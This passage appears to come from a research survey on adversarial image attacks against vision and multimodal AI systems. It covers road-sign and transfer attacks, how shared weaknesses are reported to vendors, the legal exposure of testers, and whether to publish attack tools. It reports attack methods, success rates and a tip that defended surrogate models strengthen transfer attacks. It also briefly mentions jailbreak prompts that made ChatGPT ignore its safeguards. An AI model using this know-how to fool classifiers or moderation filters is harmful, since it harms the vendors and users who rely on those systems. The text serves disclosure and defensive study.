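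The researchers tested two cars from different unnamed brands, using posters designed to be mistaken for a 5 km/h speed limit sign or a "Children Crossing" sign. Each car made ten passes per scenario on a sunny afternoon, with the poster in front of it or to one side. Between passes, they cleared the car's memory by driving it away from the site. An observer in the back seat watched the displays, and the false sign appeared on 97% of passes.

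The contrast between 97% and 6.67% is consistent with an effect of memory, but the tests also used different attack methods, cars and signs. A fair comparison would run a hiding and an appearing version of one attack on the same car. DiffSign is also stronger than older appearing attacks. In a digital test on eight detection models, it succeeded 82.7% of the time on average, compared with 17.0% for SIB. SIB succeeded 98.6% of the time on its own surrogate model but rarely on most of the others.

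In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that a DiffSign image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. But only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, so many drivers might find a DiffSign poster strange even if they did not take it for a sign.

A sign displayed on the dashboard may not change how the car drives. In a simulator test by Ma and colleagues, DiffSign's false STOP signs made the car stop in all ten runs. SIB's signs never made it stop, because the car detected them only at short range, too late to affect its decisions. SysAA would count such a late detection as a success, so it can overstate the danger of an appearing attack. The three tests on production cars recorded what the recognition system reported, and none shows a car braking or speeding because of an altered sign. A driver who is watching the road can still ignore what the system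 reports.

### Whether attackers use these methods

Very few known attacks outside research resemble the ones that researchers study. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop held by policy centres at Georgetown and Stanford. As of September that year, MITRE, a US research organisation, listed 15 case studies of attacks on AI systems. Only one, in which users corrupted the chatbot Tay through their messages, looked like a real attack of a standard academic type. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, also contained just one clear case. Both involved poisoned training data, and neither used an adversarial example.

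Musser and colleagues think MITRE's list is probably a "severe undercount", because companies do not want to draw attention to such attacks. Many security teams also lack the machine-learning expertise to recognise them. A successful evasion attack is especially easy to miss, because the operator sees only a picture that the system accepted.

Attackers may also have little reason to use adversarial examples. Musser and colleagues note that ordinary software already has many easily exploited weaknesses, and that some emerging attacks on AI are much simpler than those in research papers. Soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, for example, users were sharing prompts that made it ignore its safety guidelines. Someone who wants to avoid face recognition can try sunglasses. On the road, an attacker can make cars stop unnecessarily by putting up an ordinary STOP sign, or hide a real one from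 every car by putting a bag over it. The best published hiding attacks worked in two combinations out of 30.

These cheap methods are also visible to people, which is a drawback for the attacker. Ma and colleagues argue that an adversarial poster can pass for an advertisement, or appear on a T-shirt or the back of a vehicle, without anyone tampering with a road sign. Stickers on real signs are harder to keep secret. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Outline of Deception* that the stickers must stay in place for a long time and that road users are likely to notice a partly covered sign. They therefore place patches along the sign's edge, and report success rates of up to 90% on recognition models.

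DiffSign needs 27 minutes on one graphics card for an attack, so computing time is no obstacle. Reliability is a bigger problem, because an attacker who cannot test the car in advance does not know whether the print will work on it. The researchers at Harman needed 1,500 candidates and a screening procedure to reach 40%. This uncertainty matters less to an attacker who would be satisfied with disrupting a few of the many cars on a busy road.

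There is more reason to expect adversarial examples where people upload files. Musser and colleagues criticise much of the research for assuming that an attacker can change individual pixels. The objection is fair for a roadside camera, but anyone who uploads a picture to a moderation filter controls every pixel. The same is true of an identity check that accepts an uploaded photograph of a document. If the check requires a live camera, the attacker has to replace the camera's feed to get the same control. The workshop's participants expected attacks to be most common where defeating a model brings money, as identity fraud can, or a strategic advantage.

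When a filter rejects a picture, the uploader can also try simpler edits, such as cropping it, mirroring it or covering part of it, until a version gets through. An adversarial example becomes worthwhile when these edits fail, when repeated attempts would get the account blocked, or when the picture has to look intact. The two counts of known attacks end in September 2022, before multimodal models came into wide use, so they don't measure how often people now use adversarial examples to get past moderation or identity checks.

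## Reporting a weakness shared by many vendors

A tester who finds that the same altered images fool products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has three vendors to notify, and probably others whose products nobody has tested. The security industry has an established procedure for handling reports of a programming mistake in one vendor's software, but it suits adversarial images poorly, and researchers and vendors have not agreed on a replacement.

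### How disclosure works for ordinary software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes the process as collecting information from whoever found the vulnerability, sharing it with the parties concerned, and publishing the vulnerability and any remedies. The finder normally tells the vendor before the public, so the vendor has time to prepare a fix.

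A photo viewer might crash on a certain file because it writes past the end of a memory buffer. The finder sends the file to the vendor, where an engineer confirms the report by opening the file and seeing the crash. The vendor then corrects the faulty code and releases a new version. An authorized party assigns the flaw a CVE identifier (for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a catalogue led by MITRE), which ties it to particular versions, such as 3.2.9 and earlier. Finally, the vendor and the finder disclose the flaw publicly.

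Many organisations will never put a flaw on their list of things to fix if it has no identifier. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) explain in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that the US National Vulnerability Database accepts only flaws that have one. US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and people usually take "known" to mean "in that database". Commercial scanners similarly match installed versions against the database.

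### Where a transfer attack does not fit

Vendors seldom reveal which models or training methods their products use, so Spring and colleagues see no easy way to find everyone affected by a shared weakness. A transfer test identifies only the tested products on which the images worked. The vendors of those products may need very different amounts of time to fix them. CERT/CC observes that cloud providers can often deliver a fix to most customers quickly, while an embedded device may need new firmware or even physical replacement. If a cloud service and a car's camera share a weakness, publishing it as soon as the cloud service is fixed would leave the camera exposed.

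Reported flaws are also hard to confirm, because everyone expects a machine-learning model to make mistakes. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) gives the example of a spam filter. A report that one message got through is of little use, and even thousands of missed messages may call for nothing more than new training data. A report that gives an easy method for getting messages through is valuable. By that standard, a working attack method against a vision system is far more useful to report than one misread photograph.

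But a vendor can't confirm a success rate the way it confirms a crash. If an attack succeeds on 30% of images and the vendor tries 20 of them, it could see as few as two successes or as many as ten, and so estimate the rate at anywhere from 10% to 50%. Using a different threshold for success, which changed Yuan and colleagues' rate from 85% to 7%, would widen the disagreement.

This kind of weakness has no single faulty line of code that an engineer can correct. Cattell and colleagues list the options as retraining the model, changing its architecture or redefining what it is for. A vendor might also blur uploaded images slightly, which nearly stopped Yuan and colleagues' attack on GPT-5.4. Anyone who resubmitted the original adversarial images after such a change would think the problem was solved, even if new images could get past the blur. To check a fix, testers therefore have to run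 a new experiment and build the attack again.

Hosted services also lack the version numbers that the CVE catalogue depends on, and their vendors can replace a model without announcing it. Cattell and colleagues note that once the vendor has changed the model, nobody outside the company can reproduce the problem. CVE identifiers for hosted services are rare.

Researchers have known since 2013 that adversarial examples transfer, and most of the attack methods are already in print, so little is left to keep secret by the time test results are published. The new information is that a certain product fails at a certain rate. This helps explain why machine-learning researchers tend to publish without warning the people who develop or use the affected algorithm, which Spring and colleagues call "zero notification". They expected this custom to clash with coordinated disclosure as soon as somebody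 assigned a vulnerability identifier to a widely used product based on a new paper. They doubted that academics, who are under pressure to publish quickly, would agree to wait.

### One note for every classifier

In March 2020, CERT/CC tried to bring adversarial examples into the ordinary system for reporting vulnerabilities by publishing a vulnerability note, VU#425163. The note covers neural-network classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. It warned that an attacker who can influence such a classifier's input can make it give a wrong answer that the attacker chooses, using seconds to weeks of computing on ordinary hardware. Its examples were speech recognition, face recognition and a Tesla on a closed course that changed lanes because of stickers.

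CERT/CC did not notify any vendors, explaining that the advisory is generic and describes no specific instance. It knew of no specific practical solution, but recommended adversarial training, which makes attacks harder but not impossible, and ordinary layers of protection around the model.

The formal statement in the note is too strong if taken literally. According to it, for an image x, someone can find an x′ that differs from x by less than "some arbitrary ε" and gets an arbitrarily different label. If that means any ε, however small, the claim is false for ordinary networks. Their scores change continuously with the pixel values, so when one label clearly leads, small enough changes to the image can't alter the label. The claim is reasonable for the values of ε that attackers use, but then the value matters, and the note doesn't include one.

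VU#425163 is CERT/CC's own number for the note, which has no CVE identifier. Spring and two of his co-authors had helped write the note, and in their paper they asked whether it should have one. The rules at the time left much to the judgement of whoever assigned the identifier. An issue had to count as a vulnerability if the product's owner considered it one, should count if it violated the product's security policy, and could count if it had a negative impact. Because nobody owns gradient descent, Spring and colleagues argued that a tolerable error rate could serve as the security policy, which an attacker violates by submitting inputs that would otherwise be rare.

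The rules also determined how many identifiers to issue. Each product that implements a specification insecurely gets its own identifier, unless there is no secure way to implement the specification, in which case one identifier covers them all. Computer arithmetic with decimal fractions, for example, has well-known pitfalls that careful programmers can avoid, so each faulty program gets its own identifier. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so they concluded that, under the rules, a single identifier should cover every model trained that way.

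That conclusion requires a yes-or-no judgement about whether a method is secure, although security is a matter of degree. Adversarially trained networks also learn by gradient descent, yet in Djilani and colleagues' experiments one strong transfer attack fooled an undefended classifier 87% of the time and a defended one only 2%. If 2% is secure enough, a secure method exists and each undefended product should have its own entry. If only 0% is secure enough, all the products belong in one entry, and a vendor that has spent heavily on defence shares it with one that has done nothing.

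Gradient descent is also probably the wrong thing to blame. Tramèr and colleagues' experiment with averaged digits, which needed no surrogate, suggests that part of the weakness comes from the training data, so a model trained by another method might share it.

Several of CERT/CC's own analysts thought that the note described a type of weakness and should not get a CVE identifier. They worried that the algorithm has no owner who could fix it, and that some models are far less exposed than others to input from attackers. Many organisations also require prompt fixes for everything with a CVE identifier, and in this case there was nothing to install. Spring and colleagues weren't sure whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change.

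The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 by its reasonable worst case. Spring and colleagues gave the maximum score of 10.0 to an algorithm that could be steering a car, even after assuming that no confidential data leaks, and they suspected that the scoring system was at fault. The published note shows a base score of 0 with every component left blank. Neither score would help a security team that sorts its work by severity.

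Spring and colleagues also considered giving identifiers to individual trained models. Their test case was a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides the wearer from two public person detectors. An entry for a particular model and pattern could include more useful advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed shirt. They expected no more than several hundred such entries a year, compared with about 20,000 CVE identifiers issued in 2019. But every released model would have open entries, and researchers who saw an entry as a criticism of their work might stop sharing models.

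For a transfer attack, it seems better to record the flaw separately for each model, because the tester has measured particular systems. Someone would still have to link the entries, or readers could mistake one shared weakness for several unrelated flaws.

### CWE-1039 and the flaws filed under it

The analysts who wanted a category already had one in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's list of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities. CWE-1039 covers automated recognition that does not properly detect or handle inputs altered to make it recognise the wrong thing. GCVE's *Inadequate Detection or Handling of Adversarial Input Perturbations in Automated Recognition Mechanism*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed three CVE entries under CWE-1039 in February 2026.

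| Identifier | Product | What an attacker could do | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-20071 | Several Cisco products | Get crafted file-transfer traffic past an inspection engine | 5.8 |
| CVE-2025-26644 | Windows Hello | Spoof the sign-in system on the spot | 5.1 |
| CVE-2025-3578 | AiDex | List other users' credentials by misusing a chatbot | 9.3 |

(The AiDex score uses a newer version of the scale.) Cisco's entry is about network traffic, and AiDex's is about text prompts. Only the entry for Windows Hello, which lets people sign in to a computer with their face or fingerprint, involves something close to the image attacks that researchers study, and it gives no technical details. Searching the category would therefore reveal very little about which products are vulnerable to adversarial images.

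The Windows Hello case shows that a vendor can take a flaw of this class through every ordinary step of disclosure. Microsoft published the flaw in April 2025 with an identifier, a severity score, a list of affected versions and an update. Conditions were unusually favourable, because one vendor controlled the whole product, which had version numbers, and an error could let a stranger sign in. Spring and colleagues mention a similar flaw in Apple's Face ID, CVE-2019-8760. Apple fixed it by improving the machine-learning models but did not explain how it improved them.

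An older case, CVE-2019-20634, is closer to a transfer attack. Outsiders could collect classification scores from a system made by the security company Proofpoint and use them to train a copy of its model, which then served as a surrogate. According to Cattell and colleagues, this was the first CVE identifier for a problem caused by a machine-learning model, and the remedy involved limiting the information that the system gave out. That remedy doesn't stop an attacker who starts from a public surrogate such as CLIP, because the attacker doesn't need the scores.

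The advice attached to CWE-1039 has the same limitation. Besides adversarial training, it suggests giving less detailed outputs and transforming inputs before they reach the model. Less detailed outputs hinder attackers who query the system, but not those who rely on transfer alone. Transforming inputs is a form of pre-processing, and CERT/CC wrote in VU#425163 that defences based on pre-processing fail against an adversary who knows about them. A vendor could therefore follow the advice in CWE-1039 and still not have fixed the weakness by the standard of VU#425163.

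### What the vendors accept

A company's reward programme pays outsiders for reports of vulnerabilities, under rules that list what is in scope. When Google (2023) extended its programme to AI, it put adversarial perturbations in scope if an attacker can reliably cause a misclassification in a security control and gain something by it. A report is out of scope if the wrong output offers no compelling attack scenario and no feasible way to harm Google or its users. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* had the same wording in March 2025.

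Under this rule, a picture that reliably gets past a filter for abusive images probably qualifies, while a grey owl on Google Cloud Vision probably doesn't. The Cloud Vision case is harder to judge because a customer may have built a security control on it without Google's knowledge. It is also unclear how often an attack must work to count as reliable. IAU-FOA succeeded on 81.2% of image pairs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which may or may not be enough.

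In October 2025, Google set up a separate reward programme for AI. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, Google's security managers conceded that the scope of AI rewards had not always been clear, and said the company had paid more than $430,000 in rewards for AI products since 2023. Testers should check the new programme's rules before relying on the older wording.

In its guidance for security engineers, Microsoft treats a perturbed input as a breach of the model's input integrity. It adds that the attack may only worsen classification, without violating access controls or raising privileges. That is technically fair, but it puts these reports at a disadvantage in a system built around access and privileges. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced severity ratings for AI flaws, which the company uses to sort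 incoming reports. Microsoft also considers ease of exploitation, and a transfer attack should rate highly on that measure because anyone with the finished image can upload it.

The best overview of how OpenAI and Anthropic take reports is the survey of 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI has one form for safety incidents and another, run through the company Bugcrowd, for vulnerabilities. Anthropic takes vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a similar company. An adversarial image may count as neither a vulnerability nor a safety incident. If Claude describes an altered photograph of a church as a dog, nobody has broken into a system or been harmed. The report would be stronger if the tester could show a consequence, such as an agent approving a payment because it misread a receipt.

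Longpre and colleagues' survey also found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even where their models could plausibly have the same flaw, so the burden of telling several vendors falls on the finder. The information requested varies, from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on the form for ATLAS, MITRE's collection of attacks on AI. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has already published or is about to. This is among the most useful things a vendor could know about a transferable attack, because such attacks are often published before any vendor hears of them.

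Some of the reluctance to accept these reports rests on old evidence. Cattell and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people often consider adversarial examples a low priority and that simple techniques such as JPEG compression can defeat them, but compression barely affected Yuan and colleagues' attack in 2026. The better reason for giving them low priority is that many misreadings harm nobody. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) observes that AI vulnerabilities are harder to classify, report and fix because they often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models.

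### What researchers told the vendors

Published accounts of transfer attacks seldom give enough detail to fully compare how researchers dealt with vendors. When a paper mentions no contact, the researchers may still have written to vendors privately or agreed to keep the exchange confidential.

Mao and colleagues notified the four cloud companies partly to keep anyone from using the uploaded images, so the notice protected the study as well as the vendors. They then published success rates for each service by name, so customers could look up their own provider.

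Wang and colleagues instead agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four of their five candidate cars they had tested. This makes it harder for an attacker using stickers to pick a vulnerable car, but it also prevents the owner of a Toyota Camry or a Tesla Model 3 from finding out whether theirs was the one that failed to detect the STOP sign. The arrangement would be easier to defend if it had a time limit, as ordinary disclosures usually do, because a manufacturer has less reason to fix a flaw quickly if it knows it will never be named.

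Morgulis and colleagues and Ma and colleagues also left their cars' brands unnamed, which does not reveal whether they told the manufacturers.

One case outside image attacks closely followed the ordinary pattern. Google researchers and their collaborators found that a certain kind of prompt made ChatGPT output parts of its training data. According to Cattell and colleagues, the researchers reported this privately to OpenAI and published only after 90 days, a standard waiting period. That case involved one company and one product, whereas a team reporting an attack on six commercial models in the same way would have to start three or more waiting periods together and hold the paper until the last one ended. Another group might publish something similar in the meantime.

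Researchers also differ in whether they release code or trained weights. None of the three sign-hiding attacks that Wang and colleagues tested had public code, whereas AnyAttack's trained weights are public. Releasing either affects disclosure because it shortens the time between publication and the first attack by someone else.

### Two proposals for reform

Cattell and colleagues want to judge reports by whether the product does what its vendor says it does, rather than by whether the problem counts as a vulnerability. Under their scheme, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, each vendor publishes an extended model card that states the system's purpose and known limits. A flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside that description. Someone who finds a flaw submits sample inputs with the outputs the model should not have produced. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim and whether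 the behaviour falls outside the card's description. If the vendor rejects the report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the vendor won't show the finder.

Cattell and colleagues organised a trial at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024 in which vendors answered reports and a panel of independent experts settled disputes. This process suits transfer attacks in some ways. A report can consist of hundreds of images and a success rate, without proof that an attacker gained access to anything. The panel could also settle arguments over whether the samples were representative, which a vendor might otherwise use to dismiss any inconvenient rate.

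An obvious objection is that vendors write the model cards and could use them to exclude reports. One of the paper's examples of a scope statement lists a type of adversarial example as a known vulnerability of an image model and warns against sensitive uses. A sentence like this would rule out most of the reports discussed here. Cattell and colleagues could reply that it at least warns customers, which is more than most of them get now. They also propose extending a card's scope when many people use a model in a way its vendor did not foresee. But if a vendor publishes a sparse card, the panel has little to enforce.

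Automatic checking is another difficulty. The scheme would add reported samples to the vendor's training and testing data and rerun them on later versions to make sure that an old flaw has not returned. With adversarial images, a model could pass this check even though the flaw remains. A model trained on 100 reported images may label all of them correctly and still fail on the next 100 from the same attack. The check would need fresh images each time, made by someone who takes the vendor's new defences into account.

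The scheme also evaluates each product against its own card, so a weakness shared by ten vendors would produce ten reports and perhaps ten different verdicts, depending on what each vendor had promised.

FLARE-AI, an open-source form built by Longpre and colleagues, avoids the repeated paperwork by producing a single machine-readable report, which the finder can download or send to several developers, security agencies and flaw databases at once. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Answers to early yes-or-no questions, such as whether the flaw has already caused harm or could be used maliciously, determine which other fields appear. The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked security researchers to test early versions of the form by reporting real flaws.

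Someone who has tested six models would save time by submitting one report instead of six, but the recipients would still need to agree on a publication date. The system can identify developers only from the products that the finder names, so a vendor whose product nobody tested won't receive the report unless the finder adds that vendor or a coordinator such as CERT/CC passes the report on. Wide distribution also lets more people learn about flaws that haven't been fixed. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection would attract attackers, and their system stores no reports by default, but that doesn't protect the copies sent to recipients.

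They also warn that large companies can process machine-readable reports more easily than small ones, that people could flood the system with abusive submissions, and that any definition of a flaw involves a choice about how AI ought to behave. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. The consultation was also mostly North American and European, which matters because researchers have tried this type of attack on the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu.

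The two proposals solve different problems and could work together, with FLARE-AI delivering the report and a panel judging it. But neither gives anyone the authority to set one timetable for all the vendors, which is the most important requirement for handling a shared weakness.

### The legal position of testers

Making an adversarial image on one's own surrogate involves nobody else's computer. The legal risk begins with the upload.

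In the United States, the main criminal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access only by entering areas of a computer that are off limits to them, not by using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. On that reading, a tester who submits an altered photograph through a service's normal upload page, from their own account, is in a fairly strong legal position. Using an altered face to sign in to somebody else's computer is legally riskier, because a successful sign-in is itself unauthorised access.

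The Department of Justice also adopted a policy in May 2022 that tells federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. The department can withdraw the policy because it isn't a statute, and vendors can still sue. The policy covers the testing of security flaws, but vendors and researchers disagree about whether a misread photograph is one. Other countries have different rules. The United Kingdom's Computer Misuse Act 1990, as originally enacted, contained no defence for security research.

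Testers also risk breaking a vendor's terms of service, which may forbid automated uploads or attempts to get around a safeguard. The vendor can close a tester's account for this even if the test breaks no criminal law. Many vendors therefore publish a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow their disclosure policy. If the policy excludes adversarial images, a tester may lose both the legal protection and the reward. One vendor's promise doesn't bind another, so testing several services means reading each one's policy.

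Cattell and colleagues point out that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to adopt coordinated disclosure. This gives testers somewhere to send their reports but does not give them legal immunity for the testing. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues called for independent AI researchers to have legal protection like that for good-faith security research. Two years later, Longpre and colleagues still described safe harbours as essential and questions about researchers' liability as difficult.

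Safe harbours do not help with some material, such as sexual images of children, which can be a crime to possess whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues note that even submitting them as evidence may be illegal. An outsider studying whether adversarial changes get such images past a moderation filter has to test with lawful images from another category that the filter blocks, and leave testing with the images themselves to the vendor and the authorities.

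Attaching stickers to a real STOP sign for a road test can endanger strangers and break traffic or property law, no matter who owns the test car. Wang and colleagues avoided these problems by putting up their own signs in an empty car park.

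## Publishing general attack tools

A report to a vendor covers products the researcher has tested. Publishing the attack also affects products nobody has tested, because strangers can use a general attack tool (code or a trained generator that works on many models and classes). According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), builders of offensive security tools have faced this tension since the 1990s.

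### What there is to release

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out that AI researchers can choose how much of their work to publish, from basic insights through code and trained networks to easy-to-use tools. The table applies this range to GAKer, the generator that takes any picture as its target.

| What is public | What an attacker still has to do | What a defender gains |
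|---|---|---|
| The idea | Design the network and loss, write the code, train the generator | A warning that the weakness exists |
| The full algorithm with its settings | Write and debug the code, then train for 132 hours on one graphics card | Enough detail to rebuild the attack and look for a defence |
| The code | Train for 132 hours | A way to rerun the experiments |
| The trained generator | Supply a photograph and a target picture | Tests at almost no computing cost |
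| Finished images | Upload them | A quick check of one product, but no new attacks |

Each level of publication helps different people. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication matters most to people who are capable enough to use it but could not have worked it out themselves, whom they place in the "Goldilocks zone". A new insight helps strong teams that came close to finding it themselves. Code helps weaker teams, since a strong team could write it from the paper. Trained weights help people who cannot afford the training.

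How much the weights matter therefore depends on the cost of training. If a rented graphics card costs 50 cents an hour, training GAKer costs $66, so keeping the weights private would stop very few people. AnyAttack, which was trained on about 400 million images, would cost much more to rebuild.

Using finished adversarial images takes no skill, but they are the least general kind of release. Each one has a fixed subject and target, and a vendor can block the exact file.

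### Reasons to publish everything

Publishing an attack's code lets other people check the results. Readers can spot mistakes in the GAKer paper's text by comparing it with the tables, but to find an error in the tables, they have to run the code, which Sun and colleagues have made public. Without public code, others must rebuild an attack from its description, as Wang and colleagues did with three sign-hiding attacks. One of their copies had a success rate 24 percentage points higher than the original's.

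Public code also makes tests comparable. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine transfer attacks against the same classifiers, including only attacks with working public code. Two did very badly. The researchers had used the original code with minimal changes, so they could argue that their own programming mistakes were unlikely to be the cause.

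Defenders can also use an attack tool for adversarial training, which needs a steady supply of altered images. A generator can produce them in milliseconds. But the protection may not carry over to other attacks. For instance, training on adversarial examples from other networks gave little protection against GAKer.

Another argument for publishing is that secrecy gives false comfort. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) argues that withholding its findings would leave the people who build and use these models unaware of a threat that a determined attacker could discover independently.

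Sun and colleagues say that GAKer's success on classes its generator was not trained on highlights the risk of relying solely on keeping datasets and models confidential. This is a good reason for vendors not to treat a secret list of labels as a defence, but a weaker reason to publish the tool, because vendors can heed the warning from the result alone. The experiment also only partly supports the warning, because GAKer's surrogate had learned all the classes that were new to the generator.

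Some researchers justify releasing a tool by saying it is still weak. *Cybench* (2024), a set of hacking tasks for language models, published its code and data partly because agents at the time could not complete difficult tasks. That reason will no longer apply once the models improve, and by then the release cannot be undone.

### Reasons to hold back

A general tool can affect many products at once. Nie and colleagues show a single O-Attack image that made six leading commercial models describe the same false scene, whether they were asked for a description or asked questions about the picture. They also got unsafe images past content moderation, and their code is public. A person with this code can try the image on every service, whereas someone exploiting an ordinary software bug usually has to find out who runs the affected version.

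A flaw in a model is harder for vendors to fix than an ordinary bug. Musser and colleagues explain that a fix may require expensive retraining, may reduce performance on harmless inputs, and may not be possible. They expect companies to leave models with known flaws online more often than ordinary software with known flaws. Publishing after a short waiting period makes sense when a patch will be ready by then, but for a transferable attack, the vendor may still have no patch when the period ends.

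An attacker also needs to get only one banned picture past a filter, while the company has to deal with every altered picture that anyone uploads. A finished tool makes this worse by enabling attacks by people who could never have written it. These people gain almost nothing from a mathematical description, so the worry about unskilled attackers applies mainly to trained generators, simple programs and finished images.

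Publishing an idea without code can still help attackers indirectly. Shevlane and Dafoe note that it often leads others to do the work that makes the idea easy to use.

How much harm restraint would prevent is uncertain, since the counts of known attacks outside research are small and old.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote during a debate about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 while withholding the weights of its larger versions. Both sides borrowed ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", and its critics replied that secrecy does not work. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons from software bugs carry over to AI and tried to identify what those lessons depend on.

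They ask whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge or learned it from each other anyway, and whether attackers can use it. They ask the same about defenders. They also ask how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

An ordinary software bug does well on these tests because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. The flaw in master-key locks does badly. In 2003 a researcher, whom locksmiths called irresponsible, published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys.

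Adversarial images fall somewhere between these cases. A cloud service is easy to update, but the new model will probably still have some of the weakness. A car's camera is harder to update, so it is closer to the lock.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will harm security more than it helps in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone, which nobody can patch. This reason doesn't apply to most adversarial images, which exploit a model that its vendor can change. The conclusion may still hold for these images, but only because the available changes have significant drawbacks and give incomplete protection.

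The answer also depends on the defender. Shevlane and Dafoe expect large technology companies to be among the most likely to make such discoveries themselves, so they may learn little from a published attack. A small firm that builds a moderation filter on a public CLIP encoder has no team doing this research and could learn much more.

Their framework leaves out the other benefits of open science, including faster progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories. A finding that publication would harm security therefore doesn't settle whether to publish.

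### What an attacker gains from knowing about a defence

Fenaux and colleagues measured the value of a different disclosure, a vendor's statement that its model has a defence against adversarial examples. They used 181 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 18 as surrogates and the rest as tested models. All nine attacks were untargeted, with perturbation budgets of 8 for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet on the 0 to 255 scale.

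As in Djilani and colleagues' experiments, attacks usually worked better when the surrogate matched the tested model. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that the tested models misclassified under VNI-FGSM, an iterative attack that smooths its gradients. Without an attack, the ordinary models misclassified 24.22% and the defended ones 28.34%.

| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary tested model | Defended tested model |
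|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The researchers treated this table as a game in which the attacker wants a high error rate and the vendor a low one. In the first version, a Nash game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. Each does best by choosing at random, with the vendor using an ordinary model 21.5% of the time and the attacker using a defended surrogate 94.7% of the time. The average error rate is then 36.07%.

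In the second version, a Stackelberg game, the vendor must choose one type of model and reveal it. The vendor picks a defended model and the attacker picks a defended surrogate. The error rate is 36.41%, so knowing about the defence gains the attacker 0.34 percentage points.

The attacker gained between 0.02 and 1.04 points in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, and nothing in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, knowledge added 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10. These gains are small, though Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can cause non-trivial damage to security.

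Most forms of transparency would hurt the vendor even less than that. The attacker's whole gain in the second game comes from the rule that the vendor can't choose at random. A vendor could announce that it uses an ordinary model 21.5% of the time, and the attacker's best reply would still give an average of 36.07%, as long as the choice for each image stayed secret.

The ordinary model is also worth including in the mix for its accuracy on clean photographs, not for resistance to the attack. With a defended surrogate, VNI-FGSM raises the ordinary models' error rate by 10.62 points and the defended models' by 8.07.

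Both games assume an attacker who already knows that defended surrogates exist and when to use them. An attacker who always used an ordinary surrogate would gain much more from the vendor's statement, because switching to a defended one would raise the error rate on defended ImageNet models from 30.01% to 36.41%.

Fenaux and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of attacks used only undefended surrogates. On defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack raised the error rate by 4.61 points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.19 with a defended one. The strength of the surrogate's defence mattered little. Defended models are free to download, so attackers can use this finding as easily as testers can. Publishing the advice to use a defended surrogate may therefore help attackers more than publishing another attack program would.

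The study's tables allow a rough estimate of the effect of releasing attacks, which the study doesn't measure because the attacker has the same nine attacks in both versions of the game. Against defended models, with the moderately robust surrogate that the games use, VNI-FGSM was the strongest attack and PGN came second. If nobody had published VNI-FGSM, an attacker using PGN would have lost 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet, so withholding one such attack achieves little while similar ones remain public.

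That estimate may not hold for targeted attacks on multimodal models, where a new method can be much more effective than the others. On GPT-5.6 Luna, IAU-FOA succeeded more than twice as often as the better of the two methods it was compared with, so withholding it could have significantly hindered attackers for a while.

Shevlane and Dafoe would object to the calculation itself, because if every team reasons that its own paper adds only a point, all nine attacks become public. They want researchers to ask what they would like the whole field to decide.

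### Between full release and secrecy

One compromise is to delay releasing the code. In software, the delay is often about a month. It helps only if vendors use the time to fix their systems and nobody else releases an equivalent tool first. For example, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version to show that it was futile for OpenAI to withhold the weights.

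*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of software vulnerabilities, withholds its private targets, exploit instructions and patches while disclosure is pending, and publishes anonymised outcomes instead. It acknowledges that this limits others' ability to rerun the study independently. A team testing image services could similarly publish its success rates and withhold the adversarial images that worked.

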